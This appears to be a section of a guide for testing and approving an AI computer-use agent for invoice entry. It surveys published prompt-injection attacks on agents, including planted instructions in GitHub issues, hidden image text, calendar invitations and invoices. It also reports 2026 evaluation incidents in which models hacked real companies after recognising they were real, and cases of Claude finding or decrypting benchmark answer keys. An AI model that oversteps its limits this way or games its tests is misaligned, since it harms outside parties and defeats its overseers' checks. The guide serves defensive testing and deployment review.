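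The program that carries out the agent's actions can enforce some limits. In a small example from OpenAI, the model has to open the details of a parcel collection. The program permits only screenshots and left clicks on one control, and it rechecks the control's position just before clicking, in case the page has moved. For payments, limiting the permissions of the agent's account offers stronger protection, because the accounting program would reject the payment wherever the agent clicked.

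The invented company divides its requirements as follows:

| Requirement | How the company establishes it |
|---|---|
| Drafts match the invoices | Tests on a sample of invoices |
| The agent passes new suppliers and unreadable scans to a clerk | Tests that include these cases |
| At most 25% of invoices need review | A count during the tests |
| The agent cannot approve drafts or make payments | Rights of its account, and no access to the bank |
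| The agent cannot change a supplier's bank details | Rights of its account |
| The agent cannot send data to other websites | Network rules on its machine |

The company also has to check that its permissions work as it thinks they do. Microsoft explains that its list of permitted websites and applications stops the model from acting on anything outside the list, but doesn't stop it from opening a page there. To prevent all contact with other websites, a company would also need to block them on the network. Anthropic similarly warns that in Cowork, clicking a link in an email app can open Chrome even if the user never gave the agent permission to use it.

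An employee can run these checks without the model by logging in with the agent's account, trying to pay an invoice and edit a supplier's bank details, and then trying to reach the bank's website. If the accounting program can't let an account create drafts without also letting it make payments, the agent fails the third mark before it enters any invoices.

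## Security failures reported in preview releases

Security researchers have repeatedly taken control of AI agents by putting something harmful where the agent would come across it. Nearly all the published cases are demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts and computers. An approver can learn from them how an attack works and which defences failed, but little about how often real attacks succeed.

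The cases have three main causes, and many involve more than one. Sometimes the agent follows instructions that an attacker planted. Sometimes the agent has inherited a user's logins, so an attacker who plants instructions can reach far more than the task needs. Sometimes the software around the model has an ordinary bug. The attacks look much alike whether or not the product carried a preview label.

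### Planted instructions

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes a 2025 test of Operator, then a research preview. The researcher, who signs himself Johann, planted instructions in a GitHub issue, a discussion page where strangers can post on most software projects, and ran a website to receive the stolen data.

When he asked Operator to investigate the issue, it followed the planted text. It opened sites where the test user was logged in, copied private details from the account pages and passed them to his website. These included an email address from the forum Hacker News, and an address and phone number from Booking.com. Johann set up these demonstrations himself and reported no real victims.

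OpenAI's defences stopped some of his other attacks. Operator sometimes told him to watch what it was doing, asked him a question in the chat, or paused and showed a warning. When he tried to make it press an "Update" button on a website, it generally asked first, though on one early attempt it changed his GitHub status without asking. The data leak succeeded because it avoided actions that usually triggered a question.

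Confirmations therefore protect only the actions the developer thought to cover. Johann pointed out that some modern applications save information without anyone pressing a button. If the invented company's accounting program worked this way, a check before "Save" would come too late.

He sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before he published them. The demonstrations worked quite reliably for the first two weeks and then stopped, but he never learned what OpenAI had changed. He thought there were very likely other ways around the defences.

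Watching the agent doesn't always help, because a person may be unable to see the attack. Willison quotes 2025 findings from the browser company Brave, which hid instructions for Perplexity's Comet browser in an image. The text was too faint for a person to see, but the model could read it.

Anthropic launched Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026 (Willison, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, 2026). The same month, researchers at PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could make Cowork upload a user's files. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports their claim that Anthropic had acknowledged the same flaw in Claude Code, its coding agent, without fixing it.

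PromptArmor also criticised Anthropic for telling users not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files while encouraging them to let it organise their desktops. The criticism is fair, because many people keep sensitive files on their desktops.

Two cases from 2026 seem to involve real attackers. In the first, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the company Forever Security found a file on a customer's computer that told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install malicious software. Nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever says its product stopped the attack. When Forever tested the attack, mostly with a harmless substitute, Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts.

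The second case involved an actual loss. In June 2026, Search Engine Journal relayed another outlet's account that a cybersecurity expert in California had found illicit charges on his credit card. He blamed an add-on for Claude, which he said had instructed Claude to buy gift accounts using the digital wallet on his computer. The add-on may have contained planted instructions, but the report doesn't establish this.

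### Access from a logged-in session

On 3 March 2026, Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, announced a group of attacks on AI browsers that it calls PleaseFix. Its main example was Comet, a browser whose agent can read pages, click and fill in forms for the user. Zenity describes Comet as a released product and mentions no preview label.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* explains the first attack in detail. The researchers controlled the text of a calendar invitation and a website. Comet could reach the user's local files and online accounts. When the user asked it to accept the invitation, Comet followed the researchers' instructions, opened a file of passwords and sent the contents to their server. In one version it gave a warning after sending the data, and in another it gave none. The researchers used their own Google accounts and a file of dummy passwords.

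Any browser can open files on the computer it runs on, but normally a person has to ask for them. Perplexity gave Comet's agent the same access and let it decide for itself when a task required a file.

Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* describes the second attack, in which an attacker could steer Comet into a user's unlocked vault in the password manager 1Password, then search it for passwords or take over the whole account. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* explains that the attack misused access the user had already given the agent and did not break 1Password itself.

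Zenity reported the file attack to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. Perplexity classified it as critical and issued a fix on 23 January 2026 that blocked the agent from opening local files, regardless of the model's output. Four days later, Zenity reported a way around the block. Perplexity issued a second patch, which Zenity confirmed was effective on 13 February, 114 days after its first report. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation, which Zenity considers a weaker defence than the block.

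On a later page, *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Zenity claims to have bypassed the block by a second route. It reported the route to Perplexity but doesn't say whether Perplexity has closed it.

There are good reasons to believe Zenity's account of the file attack, even though the company benefits when customers worry about agents. Perplexity reproduced the attack before fixing it. Trail of Bits, another security firm, also identified the underlying danger in February. Its *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) traces how Comet's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history could carry private data out of a logged-in session.

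Zenity's later page, which ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration, makes broader claims with less detail. Zenity says that one malicious email and a request to summarise the inbox let its researchers copy a user's Gmail through Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. It says they also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts, and that this worked even when Claude was supposed to ask before acting. In another demonstration, OpenAI's Atlas browser sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp account. Zenity reported these attacks to the developers but gives no dates or fixes.

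Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the company LayerX bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet. Ofonagoro (2026) describes in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* an attack in which a malicious browser extension manipulates the agent, which would not be prevented by having the agent read only trusted websites.

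The invented company's agent needs its own account in the accounting program and a machine where nobody has logged in to anything else. If the agent worked in a clerk's everyday browser, a sentence in an invoice might lead it to the clerk's email, saved passwords or files.

### Flaws in the software around the model

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published AutoJack, an attack its researchers had found in AutoGen Studio. Microsoft describes AutoGen Studio, a tool for building and trying out agents, as a research prototype. The attacker needed to control only a web page that the agent would open, or a comment on that page.

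AutoGen Studio ran a service on the developer's computer that could start other programs. The service had three flaws:

- It trusted connections from the same computer, but the agent's browser was on that computer too.
- The login check skipped this service, so switching on authentication did not protect it.
- The service started whatever program a connection asked for.

Together, these flaws let a web page start a program on the developer's computer as soon as the agent opened the page. Microsoft showed this in a controlled test on one machine by opening the calculator.

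In the demonstration, the user asked the agent to summarise a page, and code on the page carried out the attack. The attack would have worked even if the model had ignored every planted instruction. Microsoft says its filter for planted instructions could sometimes stop an attacker from steering the agent to a malicious page, but cannot block the code once the page is open.

The maintainers stopped the service from taking commands from a connection request and put it behind the login check. Microsoft says the vulnerable code never appeared in a published package, so only developers who had built the tool from source during a limited period were at risk. Microsoft uses the report to recommend several of its own security products, but it also inspected the published package to check who was exposed, which makes the report more useful than a warning alone.

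In October, Forever Security disclosed flaws in the browsers built into five coding tools. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), a file in a malicious project could read the rest of the disk in Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. In Cursor, a web page could get the agent to run a program after the user pressed one key. GitHub Copilot could display a false web address. Forever Security tested the attacks on its own machines. Cursor fixed its flaw on 1 October, but Codex and VS Code were still unfixed on 29 October.

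Anthropic and Microsoft both rejected Forever's reports about reading files, pointing out that the user had already agreed to trust the project's folder. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise. The companies are right that the user made a choice, but Weizman better describes how much protection the prompt gives. A company shouldn't count a prompt as a safeguard if employees must accept it to do any work.

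Safeguards are software and can have bugs. Meta's Muse assistant runs on a separate virtual machine for each user, keeps login details away from the agent and monitors outgoing traffic. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes how NebuSec researchers used a malicious web page to bypass these protections. They could read private conversations and reach stored login details, but they did not reach other users' machines. Meta fixed every reported flaw before NebuSec published, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited them. Isolation can also fail on a user's own computer. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that experts had shown this with Cowork on a Mac.

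### Anthropic's warnings about desktop control

On 23 March 2026, Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate the user's desktop through Cowork and Claude Code. Anthropic called it a research preview and offered it to Pro and Max subscribers. The Windows version was available by 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026).

Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) warned that Claude could make mistakes and that threats were constantly changing. It advised users to start with applications they trusted and to avoid using Claude with sensitive data. Claude asked permission before using each new application, and some applications were off limits by default. Anthropic also scanned activity inside the model for signs of prompt injection, and users could stop Claude at any time.

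The same announcement encouraged people to leave Claude working while they were away, for example by assigning tasks from a phone or having Claude check email every morning. But email contains a lot of text from strangers, and Anthropic tells users on its support page to monitor Claude's work, especially early on, which is hard to do while away.

By November 2026, Anthropic had changed the label from research preview to beta, but its *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains why the permission prompts still offer limited protection. Cowork normally works only in folders the user has connected, and it asks before permanently deleting a file. Neither limit applies when Claude operates the screen. Once the user approves an application, Claude can use it to open, change or delete files anywhere the application can reach.

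Anthropic also says that users remain responsible for all actions Claude takes on their behalf. It did not offer desktop control on its Team and Enterprise plans in November, so an employee who wanted to try it on invoices would have needed an individual plan. An approver should ask whether any employee has already done this.

### What an attack needs and what the fixes removed

Anthropic says a prompt injection can succeed only if Claude can read content from outside the sources the user trusts and can take actions that could harm the user. Those actions require both access to something valuable and a way to change it or send it out. A fix can therefore remove any one of three things: the untrusted content, the access, or the ability to change or send what Claude can reach.

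| Product | What the developer did | What this took from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | OpenAI made a change that it did not explain to the finder | Unknown |
| Comet | Perplexity blocked the agent from opening local files | Access to the files, until Zenity found ways around the block |
| Comet | Perplexity made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation | Part of its ability to act |
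| AutoGen Studio | The maintainers restricted the service that started programs | The way to act |
| Muse | Meta fixed the reported flaws | Access to private data and the way to send it out |
| Desktop control in Cowork | Anthropic released it with scans, permission prompts and blocked applications | Some planted instructions and some access |

None of these measures stops the agent from reading content that an attacker might have written. Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* reports that Google, in describing the security of its Chrome agent, admits that nobody yet knows how to solve the problem of planted instructions.

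Google therefore limits the agent in several ways. Chrome restricts it to websites relevant to the task, which reduces both the untrusted content it reads and the accounts it can reach. A second model checks whether each proposed action fits the user's goal. This model receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so an attacker can't use the page to give it instructions directly. A person also has to confirm actions such as transactions. The second model and the confirmations restrict what the agent can do after it has read something malicious.

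Perplexity's block on local files did not depend on the model's judgement, but it closed only the access routes its programmers had thought of. An organisation deploying an agent should therefore test a fix itself, even when the developer and whoever found the flaw both say it works.

The invented company has limited what its agent can access and where it can send data, but the agent still has to read invoices and save drafts. A dishonest supplier could plant a sentence in an invoice that makes the agent enter a higher amount, and the finance manager might approve it without seeing the original invoice.

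The company's restrictions would still limit the damage. The agent can't change bank details, so the extra money would go to the account already on file for that supplier, and the company would know whom to ask for it back. The company could also have clerks check every invoice above a certain amount, which would limit how much a supplier could gain this way.

### Why the number of reports does not measure harm

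Researchers report attacks after finding ones that work. Zenity's team repeatedly tried its calendar invitation on its own test account, improving the text until it worked reliably. This shows that an attacker could do the same, but not how many have tried or succeeded. Estimating how often harm occurs requires knowing how many tasks agents carried out and how many ended in a loss, and none of these reports gives either number.

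Several sources can also report the same finding. Zenity described the Comet attacks in a technical report and a press release, and Help Net Security and Hackread then covered them. The OECD listed them in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards as *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026). One of the attacks stole a file of dummy passwords, so an entry in the monitor is not necessarily a case of harm.

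The number of reports depends partly on how much attention a product gets from researchers. In *AI agent security* (July 2026), Constantin described four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days. Such a cluster may mean that agents are becoming more dangerous, or that more people are looking for flaws. Google now offers up to $20,000 to anyone who shows that an agent in Chrome can cross its security boundaries. The reward should produce more reports even if the browser becomes safer.

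The total also depends on what developers count as a flaw. Anthropic declined the report that Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day, so a list of accepted reports would include only Noma's.

Reports can also miss real harm. In Zenity's demonstration, Comet still gave the user the expected result after sending the file away, so a real victim might have noticed nothing. A company that did notice might keep quiet. The lack of known victims is some reassurance, particularly where the developer fixed a flaw before anyone published it, but it does not prove nobody was harmed.

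The same Cyber Security 360 article cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. That is a reason to check permissions, but the figure doesn't measure losses, since an agent can exceed its permissions without causing one. The head of a company that sells software for managing agents relayed the figure.

An approver should be careful about choosing between two agents by counting their reported failures, because the one with fewer reports may be safer or may have had fewer people trying to break it. The invented company would learn more by trying harmless versions of the reported attacks on its own agent, starting with an invoice that contains a planted instruction.

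## Building a test environment from a reference sandbox

The hypothetical company can't safely test the agent on planted instructions, or even ordinary invoices, in its live accounting program, because wrong drafts would reach the finance manager along with the real ones. It needs a copy of the program on a machine with no connection to the live system. Developers' sample code is a starting point, but the company will have to build most of the test environment itself.

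### The parts of Anthropic's reference implementation

Anthropic publishes a complete working example that runs on Linux. If the invented company's accounting program runs only on Windows, the company can keep the example's structure but has to change nearly every part.

| Part | What it does | What the invented company changes |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual display (Xvfb) | Draws a screen in memory, without a monitor, and supplies the screenshots | Uses a Windows display of the size planned for live work |
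| Desktop (Mutter and Tint2) | Manages the windows and shows a panel like a taskbar | Uses the Windows desktop |
| Applications | Give the agent something to operate: Firefox, LibreOffice, text editors and file managers | Installs the accounting program and a PDF viewer |
| Tool code | Turns a request such as "left_click" into a real mouse or keyboard event | Rewrites it for Windows |
| Agent loop | Passes requests and results between the model and the tool code | Adds logs, limits and a way to stop |
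| Docker container | Holds the other parts and separates them from the rest of the machine | Uses a virtual machine |

A Docker container is a package of programs and settings that runs separately from other software but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Anthropic's container opens connections that let a person watch and use the desktop.

Anthropic recommends a small screen for desktop work, 1024 by 768 or 1280 by 720 pixels, and advises against anything above 1920 by 1080. The clerks at the invented company have larger monitors. The invoice form doesn't fit on the smaller screen, so the agent has to scroll to reach the tax field. If the company tested the agent on a large screen and then deployed it on a small one, the test would be easier than the real task.

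Google's *Computer use* recommends a virtual machine or a container and offers a ready-made Docker sandbox as a starting point. Its example loop controls a web browser through Playwright, a browser automation library. Each screenshot shows only the web page, and the program sends the page's address to the model as text along with it. In Anthropic's sample, the model gets a picture of the whole desktop, including any window covering the form. Google's tool can also operate desktops and phones, although its example only covers the browser. Google's example would suit a web-based accounting program better, while Anthropic's is closer to the invented company's job.

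### What the samples leave out

Anthropic provides a reference implementation to help customers get started, and tells them they can build their own environment instead. Running the reference implementation can show that the model operates a computer. Testing whether an agent enters invoices correctly also requires an accounting program, invoices and a way to check the result, none of which the implementation includes.

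The sample code also can't distinguish a harmless click from a harmful one. Anthropic's guide includes a short program that checks each click before performing it, but it only checks that the click falls within the screen, so a click on "Approve" would pass.

Samples may give the agent more tools than the job requires. Anthropic's quick-start example gives the model a text editor and a command line as well as the mouse and keyboard. The invoice agent doesn't need the text editor or the command line, and the command line would let it change files without going through the form, so the company removes both.

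Some of the code may not suit the customer's machine. Google's example clears a field before typing by pressing Meta+A and then Backspace. Meta+A selects everything on a Mac, but the usual shortcut on Windows and Linux is Control+A. On those systems, the program could leave part of the old amount in the field and type the new one next to it. A clerk would probably blame the model for this, although the fault is in the program that does the typing.

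### Turning the sample into a test environment

The company begins by installing a second copy of the accounting program, with the same version and settings, and filling it with invented data. Last year's invoices are a good basis for this data because they have the poor scans and odd layouts that made-up invoices tend to lack. An employee should replace the names, addresses and bank details in them, because the agent loop sends screenshots to the developer and real details would leave the company even if the sandbox worked perfectly.

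An invented supplier may turn out to exist. For web and email addresses, the company can use endings such as ".example" and ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

The next job is to separate the agent's controls from the desktop it operates. In Anthropic's sample, the loop that controls the agent runs in the same container as the desktop. This is convenient for a demonstration, but for testing, the company should move the loop to a second machine, along with the logs, the correct answers and the API key (the secret code that gives access to the developer's model). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that run its cybersecurity tests to keep such keys out of the test environment.

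According to *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic moved the loop out of Cowork's virtual machine because any failure while the machine was starting had made Cowork unusable. With the loop outside, Claude could still respond and help the user find the fault.

Moving the loop also simplifies the network rules. Only the second machine has to reach the developer's model, so the test desktop needs no internet connection, only a connection to the copied accounting database. If a job requires a website, the company should consider everything the agent could do there, including uploading files. Anthropic learned to treat permission to reach an address as permission to use every function available there.

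The agent then gets a throwaway account that exists only in the test copy, with a password that works nowhere else. This account should have the same permissions as the one the company plans to use in live work. If its permissions were broader, the company would learn little about what the live permissions prevent, and if they were narrower, the agent might fail for reasons that wouldn't arise in live work.

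Before each run, the company restores a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole test machine, so that it can run the same case several times from the same starting state and compare the results. Without this reset, an invoice that the agent entered on Monday would still be there on Tuesday, and the right response would change from entering it to rejecting it as a duplicate. Tests of duplicates need a different snapshot that already contains the first invoice. The reset must also clear anything the agent keeps between sessions, such as notes or memory, because a planted instruction stored there would carry over to the next session.

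The second machine records every action. For each one, the log should contain the model's request, what the program did, the time, and the screenshots before and after. It should also identify the versions of the model, the instructions and the accounting program, since a change to any of them could change the score. The models that support Anthropic's newest tool leave out their reasoning by default, so the company has to request a summary if it wants to use one to diagnose errors.

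The score should come from the accounting program's records after the run rather than from the agent's own report. A read-only account exports the invented program's lists of drafts and suppliers, and a script on the second machine compares them with the correct answers. For an ordinary invoice, the script checks that there is exactly one new draft, that every field matches and that nothing else has changed. This would catch an agent that entered the invoice correctly but also edited the supplier's address.

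The agent must have no access to the script or the answers. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a software project's history for the answers to a coding test. In another case, Claude recognised the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

### Containers, virtual machines and hosted environments

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. A hosted environment is a machine, often a virtual one, that another company runs. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares these options for Claude Code, its coding agent, and rates how much effort each takes to set up, but gives no prices. The ratings in this table are Anthropic's and may differ somewhat for a desktop agent.

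| Environment | What it isolates | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The agent's programs and files | It shares the host's kernel, so a flaw there could affect the host | Medium to high effort for a custom one |
| Virtual machine | A full operating system with its own kernel | The agent can still damage folders and use connections that the company opens to it | High effort, and a full system has to start |
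| Hosted environment | A full operating system on the provider's equipment | The provider holds the test data, and the agent may still have internet access | No set-up for Anthropic's hosted coding sessions, which require a subscription |

Anthropic says a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation. The invented company would need one anyway, because a Linux container can't run its Windows program. A company with a web-based accounting program could reasonably choose a container, especially if it already uses containers and the test data are all invented.

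Hosting saves work, but it isn't available for every combination of model and tool. Anthropic's computer use tool doesn't work in Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted agent service, so a customer who wants a hosted desktop for it has to find one elsewhere.

Stronger isolation can also make the agent harder to supervise. Many companies install security software that monitors each computer for suspicious activity. When Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine, that software could no longer monitor what happened inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The invented company should ask its security staff about this before it builds anything.

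None of these environments makes an open network safe. An agent that can read data and connect to the internet can leak that data whether it runs in a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic has found established isolation software dependable, but a network traffic filter it wrote itself failed. A company should therefore focus its checks on the parts it has written or configured.

Running the model costs money too. Each screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for text and images. If the program sends every screenshot so far with each request, a run of 20 rounds sends 210 screenshots (1 + 2 + … + 20), or roughly 210,000 to 378,000 tokens. Developers charge less for repeated material if the program uses caching. Deleting old screenshots would save tokens, but Anthropic advises against it on its newest models because it invalidates some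 of their earlier reasoning. The company should handle old screenshots the same way in the test and in live work.

### Containment and validity are separate claims

After building the environment, the company will want to claim that the agent can't affect anything outside it (containment) and that the agent's test results are a good guide to its results in live work (validity). A machine with no network connection may contain the agent very well and still produce a useless score if the test invoices are too easy.

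Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a method for keeping such claims apart. The authors, researchers at Fujitsu, treat a sandbox as an experiment with eight components:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

In the invoice test, U is the system under test (the model, its instructions and the agent loop). E is the environment (the copied accounting program and its data), and B is the boundary (the network rules and the virtual machine). C covers the conditions the company can vary, such as the invoice type or the delay after a click. M is the monitoring, I is the means of stopping the agent, A is the stored evidence, and R is the risk that remains.

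Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence on 15 dimensions, including containment, timing, network realism and reproducibility. Each gets a grade of absent, weak, moderate or strong. For any claim D, the tester lists the dimensions whose failure would invalidate it, called Rel(D). If e(d) is the grade for dimension d, the claim can have no higher grade than

L(D) = min e(d), for all d in Rel(D).

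A claim is only as well supported as the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. For example, Singh and colleagues give the grade "absent" to the claim that agents that score well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two simulated test environments, are safe to use with real accounts. The tests provide no evidence that permissions would hold on a real account. The results support only the narrower claim that the agents complete tasks with the simulated tools.

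Suppose the invented company claims that its agent will enter at least 95% of live invoices correctly after review. It has strong evidence that its script scores drafts accurately and moderate evidence that the test invoices resemble real ones, but it has never tested the live system's delays. If those delays could cause enough errors to make the claim false, the claim's grade is "absent", and even a thousand more successful test runs without the delays wouldn't raise it.

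The rule is deliberately strict, and the grades depend on judgement. Singh and colleagues ran no new experiments, and three of their four examples concern vehicles, industrial plants or robots. They say that the rule doesn't give a probability of safety, and that strong grades throughout wouldn't prove a claim. It still helps an approver, because it stops a high success rate from hiding a test that nobody ran.

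The paper also describes two ways an attack can defeat a sandbox. In a containment breach, harm spreads outside the sandbox. In evidentiary corruption, something alters the environment or its records so that the results look better than they should. An agent that got hold of the answers would corrupt the evidence without leaving the sandbox. A test can also be invalid without an attack if it omits something that happens in live work.

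### How containment failed in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and that six were involved in the incidents. All six used environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information.

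Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company had noticed. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the last run, an internal research model broke into a third company's application.

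The models didn't reliably stop when they saw signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped, but only after the break-in. Two of the organisations had detected nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

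A later review covered 481 million transcripts and raised the number of cases to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The same partner had built all the evaluations involved.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains how the names came to match. The company normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to anyone, but it missed this little-known web address. Irregular now wants to repeat this check before each run, because people are always registering new addresses. It also switched off the affected test, reviewed the logs and expanded its manual review of what models do.

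Meta disclosed a similar case in August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta said it was investigating but wouldn't tell NPR (2026) more about what the model did. According to a report that Willison quotes, Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran.

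Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular told the site the incident wasn't a "sandbox escape". The distinction is fair, because Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. The open connection is more relevant to an ordinary company, which is much more likely to get a setting wrong than to face an agent that finds an unknown flaw. But sandbox software can fail too, and Anthropic had only partially mitigated the Cowork flaw that Fadilpašić reported in July.

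Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what people intend. A month later, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It acknowledged that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and built an automatic check that blocks an attempt to leave the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person.

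Anthropic also asked outside testers to verify that the environment is closed before every evaluation, monitor runs as they happen, and confirm that each task has a solution. Agents that can't complete a task are more likely to look for a way around it. Instructions should set limits directly, for example "You should not access the internet", rather than tell the model that it has no access, which may be untrue.

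Anthropic said in a later assessment that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed such severe misbehaviour. It has since added a test with a deliberate misconfiguration and no permitted solution.

An invoice test is much less dangerous than these evaluations. Anthropic had instructed its models to attack and had removed the cybersecurity safeguards that its released products have. The invented company would do neither, but it could easily make the same mistake about its network, for example if the company and an IT contractor each assumed that the other would block the internet connection.

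Watching the agent for a while wouldn't reliably reveal the mistake. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 200 invoices would have about a 2% chance of showing an incident. An employee can find the open connection in a minute by trying to open a website from the test machine.

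### How an easy test flatters the agent

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet. The invented company has a milder version of this problem, because a sealed copy of its accounting program protects everyone else but can also remove the interruptions that make the live job difficult.

For example, a fresh copy of the program with only one user may never show the pop-ups that might appear in the live version, such as an update announcement or a warning that another user has opened the same record. If a pop-up covers the "Save" button, the agent has to notice it, decide whether closing it is safe and return to the form. A test in which no pop-ups appear can't measure whether the agent is able to do this.

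Logins cause similar trouble. A short test starts with the program open and finishes before the session expires. During a night's work on 200 invoices, the program might log the agent out halfway through a draft. An agent that resumed carelessly could enter the invoice twice, lose half the fields, or ask for a password that the company has deliberately withheld. The right response may be to stop and leave the invoice for a clerk. The company can score this response only if it makes the session expire during the test.

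Delays can lead an agent to repeat a correct action by mistake. Anthropic's sample code for slow applications waits half a second after a click. Google's example waits up to five seconds for a page to load, then one second more. On the test machine, the accounting program might save a draft almost at once. If the live program took three seconds, a loop with a half-second wait would send the model a screenshot of the unsaved form. Because the click would appear to have missed, the model might press "Save" again and create a duplicate.

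An agent that scores 98% on a test with only honest invoices may still obey the first planted instruction it reads. Adding a few invoices that contain planted instructions can reveal an obvious weakness, but a proper estimate of the attack success rate needs a separate test with many varied attacks.

Even occasional interruptions can change the decision. Suppose the agent enters 96% of invoices correctly when nothing interrupts it. The clerks check a random quarter and correct all the errors they find, which leaves 3% of invoices wrong, so the agent appears to meet the 95% pass mark. Now suppose that 10% of live invoices involve an interruption, and that the agent gets only 60% of those right. Its overall accuracy falls to

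0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 60% = 92.4%.

After the same review, 5.7% of invoices are wrong, and the agent fails. These figures are invented, but they show why the company should find out how often interruptions happen. Clerks could count the pop-ups, expired sessions and long waits during two ordinary weeks. The company can then reproduce these interruptions at about the same rate and run extra cases of each kind to see how the agent handles them.

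An unrealistic test can also change the agent's behaviour if the agent recognises it as a test. Ordinary names and plausible amounts make this less likely, whereas a supplier called "Test Supplier 3" might give the test away. Anthropic's API adds a statement to every computer-use request that the model has access to a "sandboxed computing environment", but this doesn't reveal a test because the statement appears in live work too.

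### Checks before the first test

Someone who didn't build the environment should carry out these checks. If one fails, the company should fix the problem and repeat all the checks from the first, since the fix may have changed something else. It should also repeat them whenever it changes the environment, and run the network check before every batch of tests.

1. From the test desktop, try to open a public website, the company's bank and the live accounting system. All three attempts should fail.
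2. Search the test desktop for real invoices, saved passwords, API keys and employees' accounts. Remove any that turn up.
3. Log in as the agent and try to approve a draft, make a payment and change a supplier's bank details. The program should refuse each time.
4. Look up the invented suppliers' names and web addresses. Replace any that belong to a real business.
5. Compare the screen size, software versions, waiting times and permissions with those planned for live work. Write down every difference and the errors it could hide.
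6. Read the agent's instructions. They should state what the agent may and may not do as direct orders, without relying on claims about what the environment prevents.
7. Have a clerk complete one case of each kind by hand, including those that should end with a request for help. Correct any case that has no permitted solution.
8. Give the scoring script a correct draft, a draft with one wrong digit, a duplicate and a correct draft accompanied by a changed supplier record. It should pass only the first.
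9. Trigger a pop-up, an expired session and a slow save. Check that the screenshots show what a person at the machine would see.
10. Enter a draft, restore the snapshot and confirm that the draft has gone, along with any notes the agent could have kept.
11. Perform a few actions and find them in the log on the second machine. Then try to open the log, the scoring script and the correct answers from the test desktop, which should be impossible.
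12. Start a run and stop it halfway through an invoice. The agent should take no further action, and the log should show where it stopped.

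## Measuring task success and repeatability

Once the test environment passes its checks, the invented company can measure how many invoices the agent gets right. Developers already publish success rates for their agents, some above 80%. These rates come from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run on any agent. A benchmark score can help a company decide which agents to try, but it measures performance on tasks other than the company's own, and its meaning depends on the scoring rules.

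### What OSWorld measures

OSWorld is one of the most widely used benchmarks for computer-use agents. Each task starts from a prepared desktop and an instruction in ordinary language, and a script checks the result after the agent stops. The tasks involve common programs such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and Chrome. XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, lists 369 tasks on its website, *OSWorld*, and lets testers leave out eight that depend on Google Drive.

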